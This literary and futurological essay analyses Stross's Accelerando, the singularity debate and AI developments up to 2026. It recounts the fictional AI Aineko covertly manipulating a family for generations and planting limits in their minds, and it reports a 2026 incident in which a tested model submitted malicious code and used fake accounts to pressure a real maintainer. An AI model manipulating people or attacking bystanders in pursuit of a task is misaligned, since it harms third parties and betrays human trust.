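Hanson's case for property law depends on humans and machines using the same law. But in "Curator" anyone can buy a ready-made legal system and have it altered to fit. Sirhan suspects that the bailiffs are using a cheap one, perhaps the code of Amber's own fallen state. A blog post, *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), also suggests that AIs free to ignore human life and property may defeat those that respect them. It compares this to Spiegelman's monster, a virus's genetic material that the biologist Sol Spiegelman copied repeatedly in a test tube in the 1960s. The shortest strands copied fastest, and within 74 rounds the molecule had lost more than four-fifths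 of its length.

How much an AI would gain by ignoring human property depends on what the humans own. According to "Router", turning all the planets into processors would make room for as many minds as a galaxy with ten billion people around every star. Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so if people were willing to live as uploads, one part in a hundred billion of that capacity would hold ten billion of them. An AI that gave up that share of its processors would hardly be slower than one that didn't, so competition alone would give it little reason to evict them. But keeping the Earth for people would take far more, since it makes up about half the rock in the inner solar system.

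Redistribution would therefore take few resources if it only had to support minds but many if it had to preserve planets, and someone would have to enforce it in either case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how job losses could leave people unable to afford to survive. It places much of the remedy in how societies adopt AI and provide for people's needs, rather than in the AI systems. Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* explores how well things might go if such provision worked. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, the book imagines machines that do all valuable work at almost no cost, leaving people free to enjoy the results. The technology is much like that in his 2004 scenarios, but humans still receive what it produces.

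Stross's characters get no such settlement from their successors. Pamela remembers the transition as a time of forced conversions and people "starving among plenty". She compares it to ethnic cleansing, in which those in power herd people into a ghetto and then decide that "bullets are cheaper than bread".

Marszalski reads Economics 2.0 as a dystopia and considers joining it suicidal from a traditional human point of view. In this reading, Stross agrees with Bostrom that a future economy may have no place for human minds, and suggests that people should stay out of it but use some of its improvements to mind and body. Marszalski also thinks that energy and computing power are no longer scarce after the singularity. This is harder to accept, because the minds inside the alien brain are short of matter and bandwidth, and those in the solar system are still taking planets apart to get more.

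Marszalski compares the Saturn colony to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Bostrom proposed a singleton because it could change what competition rewards for everyone at once. Saturn's government cannot do that. It bans its own citizens from forming limited liability companies, but it cannot tax the Vile Offspring or stop them from dismantling the Earth.

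## Who survives, who tells the story, and whether the book is hopeful

On the last page of *Accelerando*, Manfred and Pamela are together again, centuries after their divorce, in a colony where the necessities of life are free. Stross has said more than once that this isn't a happy ending, though it looks like one.

Raymond Arnold takes the more hopeful view, with reservations. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* presents the novel as a detailed picture of a future that some AI optimists seem to expect. In that future, many powers compete, defensive technology stops any of them from destroying the rest, and something like a normal economy continues. Nobody builds a single friendly superintelligence that could impose permanent safeguards. Arnold thinks such a world is unlikely and that the novel is about as optimistic as a coherent story set in one could be, and even doubts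 that humans would survive there as well as they do in the book.

Stross replied beneath the post that the book is "a lot less optimistic" than Arnold thought. He explained that the narrator is Aineko, a superintelligent AI that looks like a cat because people are easier to manipulate when they think it is a pet. The humans in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons. Arnold answered that he had missed this or forgotten it.

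In "Crib sheet: Accelerando", a 2013 post on his blog, Stross wrote that most of humanity dies in the background of what looks like a techno-optimist novel, and he called the cat's body "a sock puppet wielded by an abusive monster". He went further in May 2026, posting as cstross on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where he wrote that by the end of the book the entire species is extinct, "surviving only as simulations/memories recalled by something arguably not alive".

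Arnold and Stross agree that humans would probably not survive a future like this, but disagree about whether the book shows them surviving. This is partly because Arnold's post tries not to give away the plot. It reprints mainly the bulletins and in places replaces Aineko's name with "[spoilers]", which removes the character Stross's interpretation depends on. But readers of the whole book could miss Stross's point too. DD-B (2005), in *Book Note*, thought the novel excellent but remarked that "we never get any explanation of the cat".

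### What Aineko does to the family

*Survivor*, the last chapter, explains a good deal about the cat, Aineko (Stross, 2005). It is set about two centuries after the family leaves Saturn. Sirhan and his wife Rita live in New Japan, a colony inside a diamond cylinder fifty kilometres long, with Manni, the seven-year-old clone of Manfred. When Aineko turns up, it tells Sirhan that its model of human consciousness is complete and that it is always one jump ahead of him.

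Aineko then admits that it has managed the family for generations. It brought Manfred and Pamela together to produce a child, and used "crude emotional conditioning" on Manfred around the time of the divorce. It split the couple up because "a contented Manfred is an idle Manfred", and by the time he burned out, Amber was ready to replace him. Sirhan believes it also shifted Amber's affections from Sadeq to another man. Aineko calls raising Macxes a good hobby, but finds them limited as pets because they refuse to stop being human.

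If this is true, it changes the meaning of much of the earlier story. By breaking up the marriage, Aineko would also have set off the custody fight that led to Amber's state near Jupiter and then to the starship.

Aineko's confession isn't reliable in every detail. Manfred objects that Aineko was not yet conscious when he and Pamela divorced, and Aineko concedes that it had no breeding programme at first. Pamela warns Manfred that it lies. But the couple's reaction to its taunts is evidence that doesn't depend on Aineko's word. Both are furious, yet neither can lift a hand against it, and Manfred realises that it has planted limits in their minds.

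Aineko has come back because of a message from the far end of the router network. The sender claims to be another Manfred, a fork who left with a party of explorers, and offers a shortcut to the minds at the edge of the observable universe. Aineko suspects a trap. It wants to copy Manfred, seal the copy in a simulation with the message, and have the copy judge whether the sender is genuine. The simulation will output only a yes or no, and Aineko will then destroy it with the copy inside. In return, Aineko will leave the family alone for good. It also offers Manfred a new Pamela, reconstructed from its memories of the dead one.

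Manfred asks Aineko to spare the copy, and Aineko gives two reasons for refusing. If Aineko rescued the copy only when it answered yes, the copy would have a motive to lie. And if more than one bit left the simulation, a hostile message could hide an attack in the output. Aineko could solve the first problem by promising to rescue the copy whatever it answered. The second is harder to solve, because the message might have altered even an honest copy. If that danger is real, Aineko has a reason besides cruelty for killing the copy.

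Manfred says yes just as Pamela urges him to say no. Manni, who has been listening at the door, kills the cat's body with a blade of bone he has in place of a third hand. Manfred concludes that Aineko planned this too. It wanted to leave their lives, and gave them good reasons to hate it so they would feel the matter was closed.

### Is Aineko the narrator?

The novel contains good evidence that Aineko tells the story. "Survivor" opens by measuring time in "successive visits to the Macx dynasty", and Aineko is the visitor. A few lines later the narrator says "I" and wonders who "we" will find. When Aineko first meets Manni, it offers to tell him a story if Manni takes Aineko to his father. In a later passage that begins "Once upon a time there was a pet cat", the narrator asks whether anyone in the family ever thought to find out what Aineko wanted.

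The narrator also sounds like Aineko. The narrator calls people "canned apes" and describes their colonies as an infestation, and Aineko calls them "naked apes" to their faces. The greetings in the earlier bulletins, which range from "human" to "little tapeworm", also fit a speaker who belongs to neither group.

The chapter explains how Aineko, the cat, could know what Manfred was thinking in Amsterdam. Pamela says that posthumans can accurately simulate a person's inner states, especially after years of access to the devices that store the person's memories. Aineko had that access, so it could reconstruct scenes from before it was conscious.

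The start of "Troubadour" may contain an earlier hint, when Manfred's "monster" runs in his shadow, "never halting". Programmers say a program halts when it finishes, and in "Survivor" Aineko boasts of thinking its way around Sirhan's "halting states". But the monster could equally be Manfred's network of companies.

The main evidence against Aineko as narrator is that the book always refers to it in the third person. This evidence is weak, since narrators sometimes refer to themselves that way, and a narrator that manipulates people has a reason to.

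### Are the last humans simulations?

Stross's other claim has less support. The narrator does call a public space in New Japan "meatspace, or a reasonable simulation thereof", and says of the divorce and the old ideological quarrel, "if indeed they ever happened". Manfred asks whether his memories are real. Pamela really is Aineko's reconstruction, although she now has a body and walks around the colony.

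The plot suggests that Aineko is not already running everyone in New Japan. Aineko complains that it cannot steal a copy of Manfred from the temple of history, the archive that stores his mind. It also cannot use its own model of him, which knows too much about Aineko. It needs a Manfred "who hasn't been a part of me". If Aineko were running everyone in New Japan, the Manfred it bargains with would be part of it and useless for the test. Aineko would be negotiating with its own simulation, and the chapter gives no reason for it to do that.

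A darker possibility is that the Manfred on the last page is the copy in the sealed simulation. Aineko says the copy will have "a lifetime or two" of experiences before it dies, which is enough time for a reunion with Pamela. But the copy's job is to examine the message, and the Manfred on the last page never sees it. He also speaks of the copy as someone else, telling Pamela that Aineko has probably killed the copy by now.

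A narrator that can simulate people perfectly could have produced every sentence of the chapter whether or not New Japan exists, so no passage can prove Stross right or wrong. The simplest reading that fits the text is that Aineko tells the story and the settlers exist independently of it. This explains the narrator's voice and makes better sense of the bargain.

Critics have long disagreed about how much an author's explanation of a work should count. In 1946 W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that readers should judge a work by its text, not by what the author intended. E. D. Hirsch replied in 1967 that without the author's intention there is no way to tell a correct interpretation from an incorrect one. A reasonable middle position is to let the author decide between readings that fit the text about equally well, but not let later comments override the plot. On that basis, Stross's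 word is enough to confirm that Aineko is the narrator, but it counts for less on the simulations, where the plot is evidence against his explanation.

In November 2003, Stross said in Lebkowsky's discussion that another novel, *Glasshouse*, was set several hundred years after the events of *Accelerando*. Its characters live in human societies joined by wormhole gates much like New Japan's. This suggests he then expected the settlers to have a future, though he didn't finish *Accelerando* until April 2004 and could have changed his mind.

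### Does a copy count as survival?

Stross could be right about the simulations without everyone being dead. Amber spends years as a simulation aboard the *Field Circus*, and the story treats her as alive throughout. Whether she is the same person who grew up near Jupiter depends on what it takes for a person to survive.

According to one view, survival requires psychological continuity. Someone in the future must have your memories, intentions and character, linked to yours by an overlapping chain, and must have them because you did. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, developed this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars, and he argued that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. If the machine built two replicas, they could not both be the traveller, because they would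 not be the same person as each other. Parfit argued that each replica would still preserve everything worth wanting in survival, and concluded that identity is not what matters.

According to the other view, a person is a living body, or at least a living brain, and dies when it does. Bernard Williams defended bodily continuity in the 1950s with a similar case. Suppose a man wakes up with the character and apparent memories of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up Parliament in 1605. The same could happen to his brother. They can't both be Guy Fawkes, so having the memories isn't enough to make either man Fawkes.

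**The two Ambers.** On the bodily view, the Amber who stayed near Jupiter was the original, and the woman who comes home is a newer person who remembers the original's childhood. On Parfit's view, the girl who was scanned lives on in both. On either view, Sirhan has lost his mother, because the Amber who comes home has none of the other Amber's memories of him. He tells Rita that he is older than this version of his mother.

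During the election on Saturn, Amber sends out about six million copies of herself to talk to voters. About six of them change so much that they register as separate citizens, and one elopes with a swarm of modified honeybees. In this society, a copy becomes a new person gradually. This is close to Parfit's view that losing a copy matters little as long as a near-duplicate lives on.

The copy that Aineko wants to destroy is different, because after a lifetime or two in the simulation it would have little in common with the Manfred outside. Aineko argues that Manfred is already a copy, since his body replaces all its atoms every few years. At most, this shows that Manfred doesn't depend on particular atoms, not that killing someone with a lifetime of his own memories is harmless.

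The child Manni has Manfred's genes but a different body and, at first, none of his memories. He is therefore a new person, like a twin born very late, whether identity depends on bodily or psychological continuity. Aineko agrees, and insists on "a Manfred with a sense of continuity". Yet Sirhan begins to say that Manni "hasn't been grown-up for" some time, and Aineko talks about long-lived humans who need a "flush and reset". These remarks suggest that Manni may be an older man made young again, with his memory wiped. If so, he is the same person as that man by bodily continuity but not by psychological continuity.

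By the end, Manni and Manfred are harder to separate. An adult software version of Manni takes in Manfred's memories and then merges with the newly revived Manfred, who now remembers having been Manni.

The Vile Offspring resimulate dead people from history, building new minds by working backwards from each person's documented works and a genome inferred from relatives. They send these minds to Saturn, where charities give them bodies. The city's guide tells the newcomers that their memories are fabricated and that this is the first time they have been alive.

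Both views support the guide. The bodies are new, and although Parfit allowed that any cause could preserve a memory, there has to be one. A resimulated person who seems to remember a childhood illness really remembers it only if the illness somehow led to the memory. If the original wrote about the illness, there is at least a weak connection, but the Vile Offspring must have invented most of the other memories. The guide makes an exception for people who died after the singularity, who may be genuine resurrections. The law makes a similar distinction. A resimulated person may take the dead person's name but inherits no property, whereas the returning Amber owes her other self's debts.

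The Pamela of "Survivor" is between an upload and a resimulated person. Aineko built her from its own model of Pamela, but it had known the real Pamela for decades, and the new one remembers setting out from Saturn on the trip that killed her. Parfit could count her as a survivor if the model preserved what Pamela actually thought and felt. If Aineko filled the gaps with good guesses, she is a resimulated person with unusually convincing memories.

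### What this does to the ending

Everyone who moved from Saturn to the new colonies seems to have travelled as stored data. Sirhan tells Manfred's ghost that he and Rita were also dead for part of the time. They spent about a century in storage before the colony gave them bodies. How one reads the ending therefore depends on two separate questions: what the settlers are made of and what counts as survival.

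| | The settlers have real bodies | Aineko is simulating them |
|---|---|---|
| **Psychological continuity** | The emigrants survived the journey. | Anyone whose mind Aineko copied survives. Anyone it reconstructed from the outside may not. |
| **Bodily continuity** | The emigrants died when they became data, but their children are new living humans. | Nobody survives. |

Stross's statement that the species is extinct fits only the right-hand column. Even there, someone who accepts Parfit's view could reply that surviving as a simulation is still surviving. The narrator of "Elector" also leaves this question open, putting the human population at six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether forks and simulations of the dead count as people.

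If the settlers are simulated, they are still in a terrible position, because Aineko could alter or delete them whenever it liked. If it kept to its plan, it has already killed at least one copy of Manfred. Arnold's "reasonably nice" would describe that life poorly, however well the simulation preserved their memories. The phrase fits better if the settlers have bodies, at least for those who escaped. They are safe and comfortable, although the family owes some of its peace to Aineko's decision to leave.

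How hopeful the book is also depends on the Vile Offspring, because they have taken over nearly everything humans lost. Arnold points out that Stross deliberately leaves it unclear whether they are conscious, or have anything else that would give their lives moral value. If they are conscious and live well, the former planets may support far more happiness than Earth ever did, and the story is a disaster for humans but perhaps not overall. If they aren't conscious, most of the solar system has become machinery that nobody experiences or enjoys.

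The bulletins support both readings. In "Router" the solar system is "finally rising to consciousness", and a million human civilisations flourish in a corner of the new world-mind. In "Elector" the narrator compares the activity there to digestion and the immune system, which work without conscious control. If the narrator is Aineko, even the cheerful version comes from a machine that has spent generations managing how people feel.

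## Stross's 2011 arguments against the singularity

After *Accelerando* came out, Stross kept getting emails from readers who assumed he expected a singularity soon and looked forward to it. Posting as cstross, he has since described the book as ending with humanity extinct. He answered these readers on his blog on 22 June 2011 in *Three arguments against the singularity*, where he summed up his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist."

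The long version of his argument is more cautious. Stross said he could not prove that a machine of human intelligence would never turn itself into something like a god, that uploading would fail, or that we are not living in a simulation. He could only guess at the odds of any of these, and he thought they were poor. He concluded that it was unwise to live as though any of this would arrive in his lifetime.

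Stross also forecast that there would be no hard takeoff, slow takeoff or other exponential outburst driven by AI. He expected people to live among "increasingly solicitous machines" that would sense and respond to our needs. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted this passage the same day. Stross compared the machines' intelligence to a serving hand rather than a commanding brain, and thought they would put us at risk of disaster only if we had self-destructive impulses.

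### A machine with a will of its own

Stross's first argument is about what people will choose to build. It has four premises:

1. Engineers can reach superhuman AI only by first building AI equivalent to a human.
2. Human intelligence grew out of the human body, and evolution kept it because it helped our ancestors survive.
3. People who pay for a machine want work from it. They have no use for one that sleeps, sulks, slacks off or has motives of its own, so they will leave those features out.
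4. A conscious machine might deserve rights, and switching it off might be murder. Society may therefore restrict such research, as it restricts research on human embryos.

Stross inferred that human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and that superhuman AI is therefore unlikely too. He illustrated the third premise with a self-driving car that argues about the destination and a robot housekeeper that spends all its time watching television.

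For machines that did need some form of consciousness, Stross borrowed an idea from the Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder, which he also used in his novel *Rule 34*. Some people with brain damage locate their sense of self in an outside object. Engineers might build an AI whose sense of self similarly centred on the person it served, so that it felt that person's needs as its own. Stross thought such a machine might harm its owner by accident but would never do so deliberately. He also saw almost no chance that it would make itself more intelligent and acquire new motives.

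Robin Hanson had just published his own doubts about self-improving AI, and Stross recommended them to his readers. In *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He wrote that most thoughtful believers in a singularity would agree that designers would leave out human failings where they could, but that this has little bearing on when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, whether the improvement will stay in one place, or how fast the world economy will grow as a result.

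Hanson's complaint points to an ambiguity in the word "equivalent". The first premise requires a machine that can do what humans do, but the third rules out only a machine that is like a human. An AI that could do an engineer's job without having an engineer's moods would satisfy the first premise and give the customers in the third what they want.

Other critics attacked the comparison with the hand because a hand has no goals. A system with a goal can have a reason to improve itself even if it doesn't care about itself, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability. An AI whose only goal was to cut its owner's heating bill could still work out that a faster processor and a better model of the gas market would help.

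They also pointed out that a ban fails if even one country or company ignores it and builds the machine. A commenter under the essay said they could name half a dozen people, besides themselves, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow, whatever the consequences.

Stross may have been less sure than his forecast sounded. A reader's comment under Hanson's post quotes him as saying that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen" and that he was tired of fans demanding to know how many femtoseconds remained until they could upload. These remarks fit the essay's guarded opening better than the flat prediction at its end.

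### Would self-improvement run away?

In early 2014 Ramez Naam, who writes novels about brain implants and uploads and taught at Singularity University, wrote two guest posts for Stross's blog. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, Naam agreed with Stross about incentives and ethics and even used the same example of a car with opinions. He also addressed how fast an AI could improve itself if somebody built one, which Stross had left out.

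Vinge's runaway growth in intelligence requires each generation of minds to design a better one in less time. Naam replied that applying more intelligence to a hard problem rarely makes it proportionally easier. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but chemists still cannot simulate most molecules exactly.

In his main example, the effort of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A team with an intelligence of 1 needs four units of effort to build an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI can put in twice as much effort in the same time, or eight units, which is enough to build a successor with an intelligence of √8, about 2.83, or 41 percent more than its own. The next one reaches 3.36, a gain of 19 percent. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence never passes 4.

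In Naam's original version, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes it, the AI could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The correction was needed because this figure would mean that the AI did worse than the less intelligent team that built it.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for other exponents, with each generation getting the same time and resources.

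| Effort needed for intelligence N | How far the AI's successors can surpass it |
|---|---|
| N³ | 1.4 times |
| N² | 2 times |
| N^1.5 | 4 times |
| N^1.1 | About 1,000 times |
| N | No limit |

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the effort is linear or very close to it. This follows from his assumptions, but nobody has a unit of intelligence for measuring the exponent. Resources also don't have to stay constant. If each generation had twice the computing power of the last, intelligence would double every time even under the square law. Stross had also ruled out this kind of steady exponential growth.

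Naam thought companies were evidence for his view. Intel used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. This kept chips improving at a roughly constant pace, without a sudden leap. He expected companies to want to hire the first AI cleverer than a human, but he also expected it to be far less capable than the organisations that built it. However, a company with a human-level AI can run as many copies of it as its computers will hold, which Intel cannot do with its best engineer. The company could therefore add the equivalent of Intel's whole workforce without hiring anyone.

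In *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), the novelist William Hertling offered what he called a slight rebuttal. He likened the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying quantities that nobody knows precisely. On that view, Naam's square law is one guess at one of those quantities.

### Bodies for uploads

Stross's second argument is that religious opposition would hinder mind uploading, which he thought possible in principle unless the mind is separate from the body. A working upload would imply that a person is a pattern in the brain, with no immortal soul, and people who believe their dead relatives are in heaven would fight to keep that belief. He predicted "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading became widespread.

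Several commenters under the essay, some of them Christians, thought Stross underestimated theologians. A believer could hold that the soul goes into the machine along with the personality, or that it doesn't and the upload is merely a program. Neither view requires giving up belief in the soul. Ordinary believers might still object strongly to uploading, but that might not prevent it, since abortion is widespread even though many believers object to it.

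The other half of the argument is about what an upload would do with itself. Human minds evolved to run a body among other living things, and Stross suspected that simulating the body and its surroundings would be harder than simulating the mind. He quoted Moravec, who compared a human upload in a world of software to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Moravec expected many such uploads to feel economic pressure to strip away the simulated body. In *Accelerando*, the surgery required to take part in Economics 2.0 is an extreme version of this. In the essay, Stross stressed the opposite pull, from our inborn attachment to living things, which the biologist E. O. Wilson called biophilia. He thought it would keep drawing uploads back to the real world or to a perfect imitation of it.

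But a perfect imitation would be enough to defeat the argument. An upload could live in a simulated cottage with a garden, run a thousand times faster than people outside the simulation, and do a year's research overnight. Hanson accepted that unmodified uploads would lose out in the long run, but replied that this doesn't settle whether uploads will come before other powerful AI or how long they will dominate if they come first.

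Naam gave more practical reasons for delay. IBM had simulated 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as in a cat's brain, on 147,456 processors, but the simulation ran about 600 times slower than real time. He extrapolated that a computer able to run a whole human brain at full speed would arrive by about 2035 to 2040. Getting the data is harder, because the only scanners with enough resolution cut the brain into slices 30 nanometres thick or burn it away layer by layer, so the patient cannot survive the scan.

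Naam also doubted that the simulated neurons were good enough. They had no receptors for chemicals such as serotonin, so virtual wine would have no effect on them. A simulation of the lobster ganglion would face the same problem, since dopamine changes what its circuits do. Naam still believed that uploading would work eventually, but he preferred to let someone else go first. Nobody has uploaded a human being, so Stross's predictions that uploading would start a holy war and that uploads would be homesick remain untested.

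The third argument is about Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a simulation. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, simulated people will far outnumber the originals, and we should suspect that we are simulated too. Stross answered that people inside a simulation could never test this. He also doubted that anyone capable of such a simulation would bother with ancestors as primitive as us, although the Vile Offspring in his novel do something very similar.

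Hanson replied that a tiny fraction of a huge number can still be large. If we have 10²⁰ descendants and one in a billion of them simulates a single ancestor, there will be 10¹¹ simulated people, roughly as many as have ever lived. Stross is right that the simulation idea is untestable, or nearly so. But it doesn't affect whether a singularity will happen, and it seems to be in the essay mainly because the same people like to discuss both.

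### The first argument in 2026

The solicitous machines now exist. In 2014 Naam predicted strong demand for an AI secretary that could take complex instructions, carry them out and deal with other people for its owner, and AI agents now do all of this. He and Stross were also right that customers would not pay for a car with opinions of its own.

They were wrong about how far such machines could go. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that can check every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*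 (2026).

Claude did mathematics of the highest order without a human body, childhood or sleep. It was still working for Alpöge, who guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A tool therefore did some of the thinking that Stross reserved for its human user.

The fourth premise has also failed so far. Courts and legislatures have mostly refused to treat software as a person. Despite ethical worries of the kind Stross called "huge show-stoppers", companies have gone on building more capable systems without settling whether those systems are conscious.

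Stross's prediction that there would be no runaway has not been settled, but it looks much weaker than it did in 2011. At the leading AI companies, AI now produces most of the code and a growing part of the research, so a version of Vinge's loop exists.

That does not settle the value of Naam's exponent. Human researchers and rapidly growing computing budgets account for much of the recent progress, and the square law allows steady doubling as long as the budgets keep doubling. The exponent will be tested when AI does nearly all the research or when the budgets stop growing.

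According to *August 2026 AI links* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Naam complained in 2014 that the word was losing its meaning as people began to use it for the arrival of any kind of digital mind. Vinge's stricter definition requires that humans be unable to foresee what comes next. OpenAI still makes plans, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

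Stross's assurance that we have little to fear from a machine that serves us has held up badly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that, during a test that July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

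The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so human choices made the incident possible, but nobody needed a self-destructive impulse to make them. Schroeder's design would not have given the maintainer much protection. A machine that treats its owner's needs as its own has no built-in reason to avoid harming a stranger who gets in the way, and greater devotion to its owner could make that problem worse. Since current models don't work as Schroeder proposed, his idea remains untested even for owners.

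Whether any of these systems is conscious is a separate question. In a post about his own writing, which *August 2026 AI links* quotes, Stross called language models "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment" and saw no reason to credit them with sentience. He thinks we tend to imagine a mind behind any fluent text because our ancestors lived longer if they saw lion droppings and assumed a lion was nearby. This is a reasonable warning against treating fluency as evidence of a mind. He also wrote that the models cannot connect text with the real world, which is harder to accept of a system that used fake accounts to pressure a real maintainer.

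The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness* recommends separating the question of whether AI is conscious from the question of what it can do, since one can deny that it is conscious without dismissing its abilities. Stross's first argument would have been stronger if he had done this. He may well be right that companies would not want to build conscious machines, but that is not a reason to expect no superhuman ones.

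### The bubble that was due to burst

Stross was blunter in his comments on *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, posted no later than 4 October 2025. He wrote that current AI was "definitely not actual intelligence-in-a-box", only a hype bubble that Silicon Valley grifters were inflating to keep money coming in from the credulous. He was "pretty certain" it would burst in the next few months.

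The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow also expected a crash, though unlike Stross he gave no date. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (Doctorow, 2025), he recalled answering yes when an audience member asked, after a lecture at Cornell, whether he meant that a third of the stock market was tied up in seven AI companies with no way to become profitable, and that the bubble would burst and take the whole economy with it.

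Evans (2026), a technology analyst, reported in mid-February that software shares had fallen sharply and that investors were selling one sector after another for fear that AI would disrupt it. At the same time, investors worried that AI spending would never pay off. The four biggest platform companies had just announced $650 billion of it.

Accounting helped the boom continue. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their normal operations, much of it paper gains on investments they could not easily sell. Rising valuations were increasing the profits that investors used to justify those valuations, as often happens in bubbles. In September, Doctorow's *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (2026) still mocked companies that hired sales teams for a product they feared might end humanity.

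By the end of November 2026, about fourteen months after Stross's forecast, the bubble had not burst. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) still called it a "boom/bubble" and thought nobody could tell which it was. He argued that the answer depends on how demand responds to price. If the price of computing halves and people use more than twice as much, the industry's revenue grows. If they use less than twice as much, revenue shrinks and most of the money invested in the new data centres is lost. He found the loss slightly more plausible.

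Stross was therefore wrong about the timing, but he could still be right about the crash. In the same discussion, Arnold agreed with him that AI was in a bubble and that there was something shallow about how 2025 models solved problems. But Arnold thought more training on varied problems could take them much further, and he noted that the internet had come to dominate the market even though the dot-com bubble burst.

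## The "rapture of the nerds" and the comparison with religion

In his 2011 essay Stross argued that a singularity was unlikely. Over the years he has also objected that people who look forward to one have recreated a religion, an objection mockingly called "the rapture of the nerds".

### Where the phrase came from

Writers usually credit the phrase to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, as The American Interest did in a 2007 essay on *Accelerando*. In MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), a soldier called Ellen May Ngwethu uses it to sneer at people who have uploaded themselves. *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (Sullivan, 2005), a post to a science fiction newsgroup, gave the wording as "The Rapture for Nerds!" and pointed out that the nerds in the book turn out to be right, since they had their rapture and are conscious. Another reader replied that they stay conscious only until Ellen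 destroys them.

MacLeod has denied inventing the phrase "rapture of the nerds". Stross said in a 2012 online discussion that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*). He promised to ask MacLeod again when they next met, but warned that he might not remember the answer.

The comparison is older than MacLeod's novel. McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), a profile in the Observer, called the Extropians a "cult". They were a mostly Californian group of the 1990s who hoped to live forever and upload their minds. By December 1996, members of their own mailing list were arguing about "Singularity-worship". One wrote that there was no heaven and would be no singularity, and that a good posthuman future would take hard work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 17 and later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, replied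 in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996) that his views did not come from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". He said he had learned from experience how impossible it is to imagine a mind cleverer than one's own.

If the phrase began on that list, the evidence may be gone. Yudkowsky's *Re: Nextropians* (1999) quotes another member, Harvey Newstrom, as saying that nobody archived the list's early days and that members were not allowed to copy postings to outsiders.

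### The Christian Rapture and its counterparts

In Christian belief, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes the faithful up from the earth. The main text is Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which dead believers rise first and living ones join them in the clouds. From about 1830, the preacher John Nelson Darby popularised a version in which believers vanish before a time of disasters that everyone else must live through. Many evangelical Protestants accept this version, but the Catholic and Orthodox churches do not teach it.

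Americans in the 1990s knew the idea of the Rapture well. Roberts and Hogan, in the journal *boundary 2 online*, describe how a tiny Christian press had enormous success around the turn of the millennium with the *Left Behind* novels, which follow people who miss the Rapture. In 1999, the technology business magazine *Red Herring* began its review of Hans Moravec's book *Robot* by quoting a bumper sticker: "In the event of the Rapture, this car will be driverless."

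Most parts of the belief have a counterpart in hopes for a singularity, and *Accelerando* has a version of each.

| The Rapture | Hopes for a singularity | *Accelerando* |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes in an instant. | Intelligence explodes within days or years. | Decades later, nobody is sure when it happened, or whether it did. |
| Christ takes up the faithful. | People upload themselves. | Eight in ten living humans join the new forms of life. |
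| Unbelievers stay behind. | People who refuse the technology stay behind. | The devout stay behind. |
| The saved live forever. | Software never has to age. | The guide for newcomers to Saturn warns that "software is not immortal". |
| The dead rise. | Machines rebuild the dead from records. | The dead arrive on Saturn as refugees. |
| God rules. | A superintelligence rules. | "Weakly godlike intelligences" have motives that nobody understands. |

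Stross reverses the third row: the unbelievers reach the equivalent of heaven and leave the believers behind. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* reprints a bulletin in which two billion mostly unmodified humans live behind "fundamentalist firewalls" and mistake the acceleration for a collapse.

The novel's characters make the joke too. On the way to the router, Boris, a member of Amber's crew, dismisses the singularity as "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". Su Ang reminds him that he is saying this as an upload, aboard a tiny starship about three light years from home. Like Ellen in *The Cassini Division*, Boris mocks something that has already happened to people around him, and in his case to him as well.

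The novel's broadest religious joke is the Reformed Tiplerite Church of Latter-Day Saints, named partly after the physicist Frank Tipler. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler argued that computers at the end of a collapsing universe would resurrect everyone who had ever lived. The real Latter-day Saints baptise the dead by proxy, so that people who never heard the gospel can still accept it. Stross's church combines these ideas and wants to emulate every *possible* human being, so that each has a chance of salvation.

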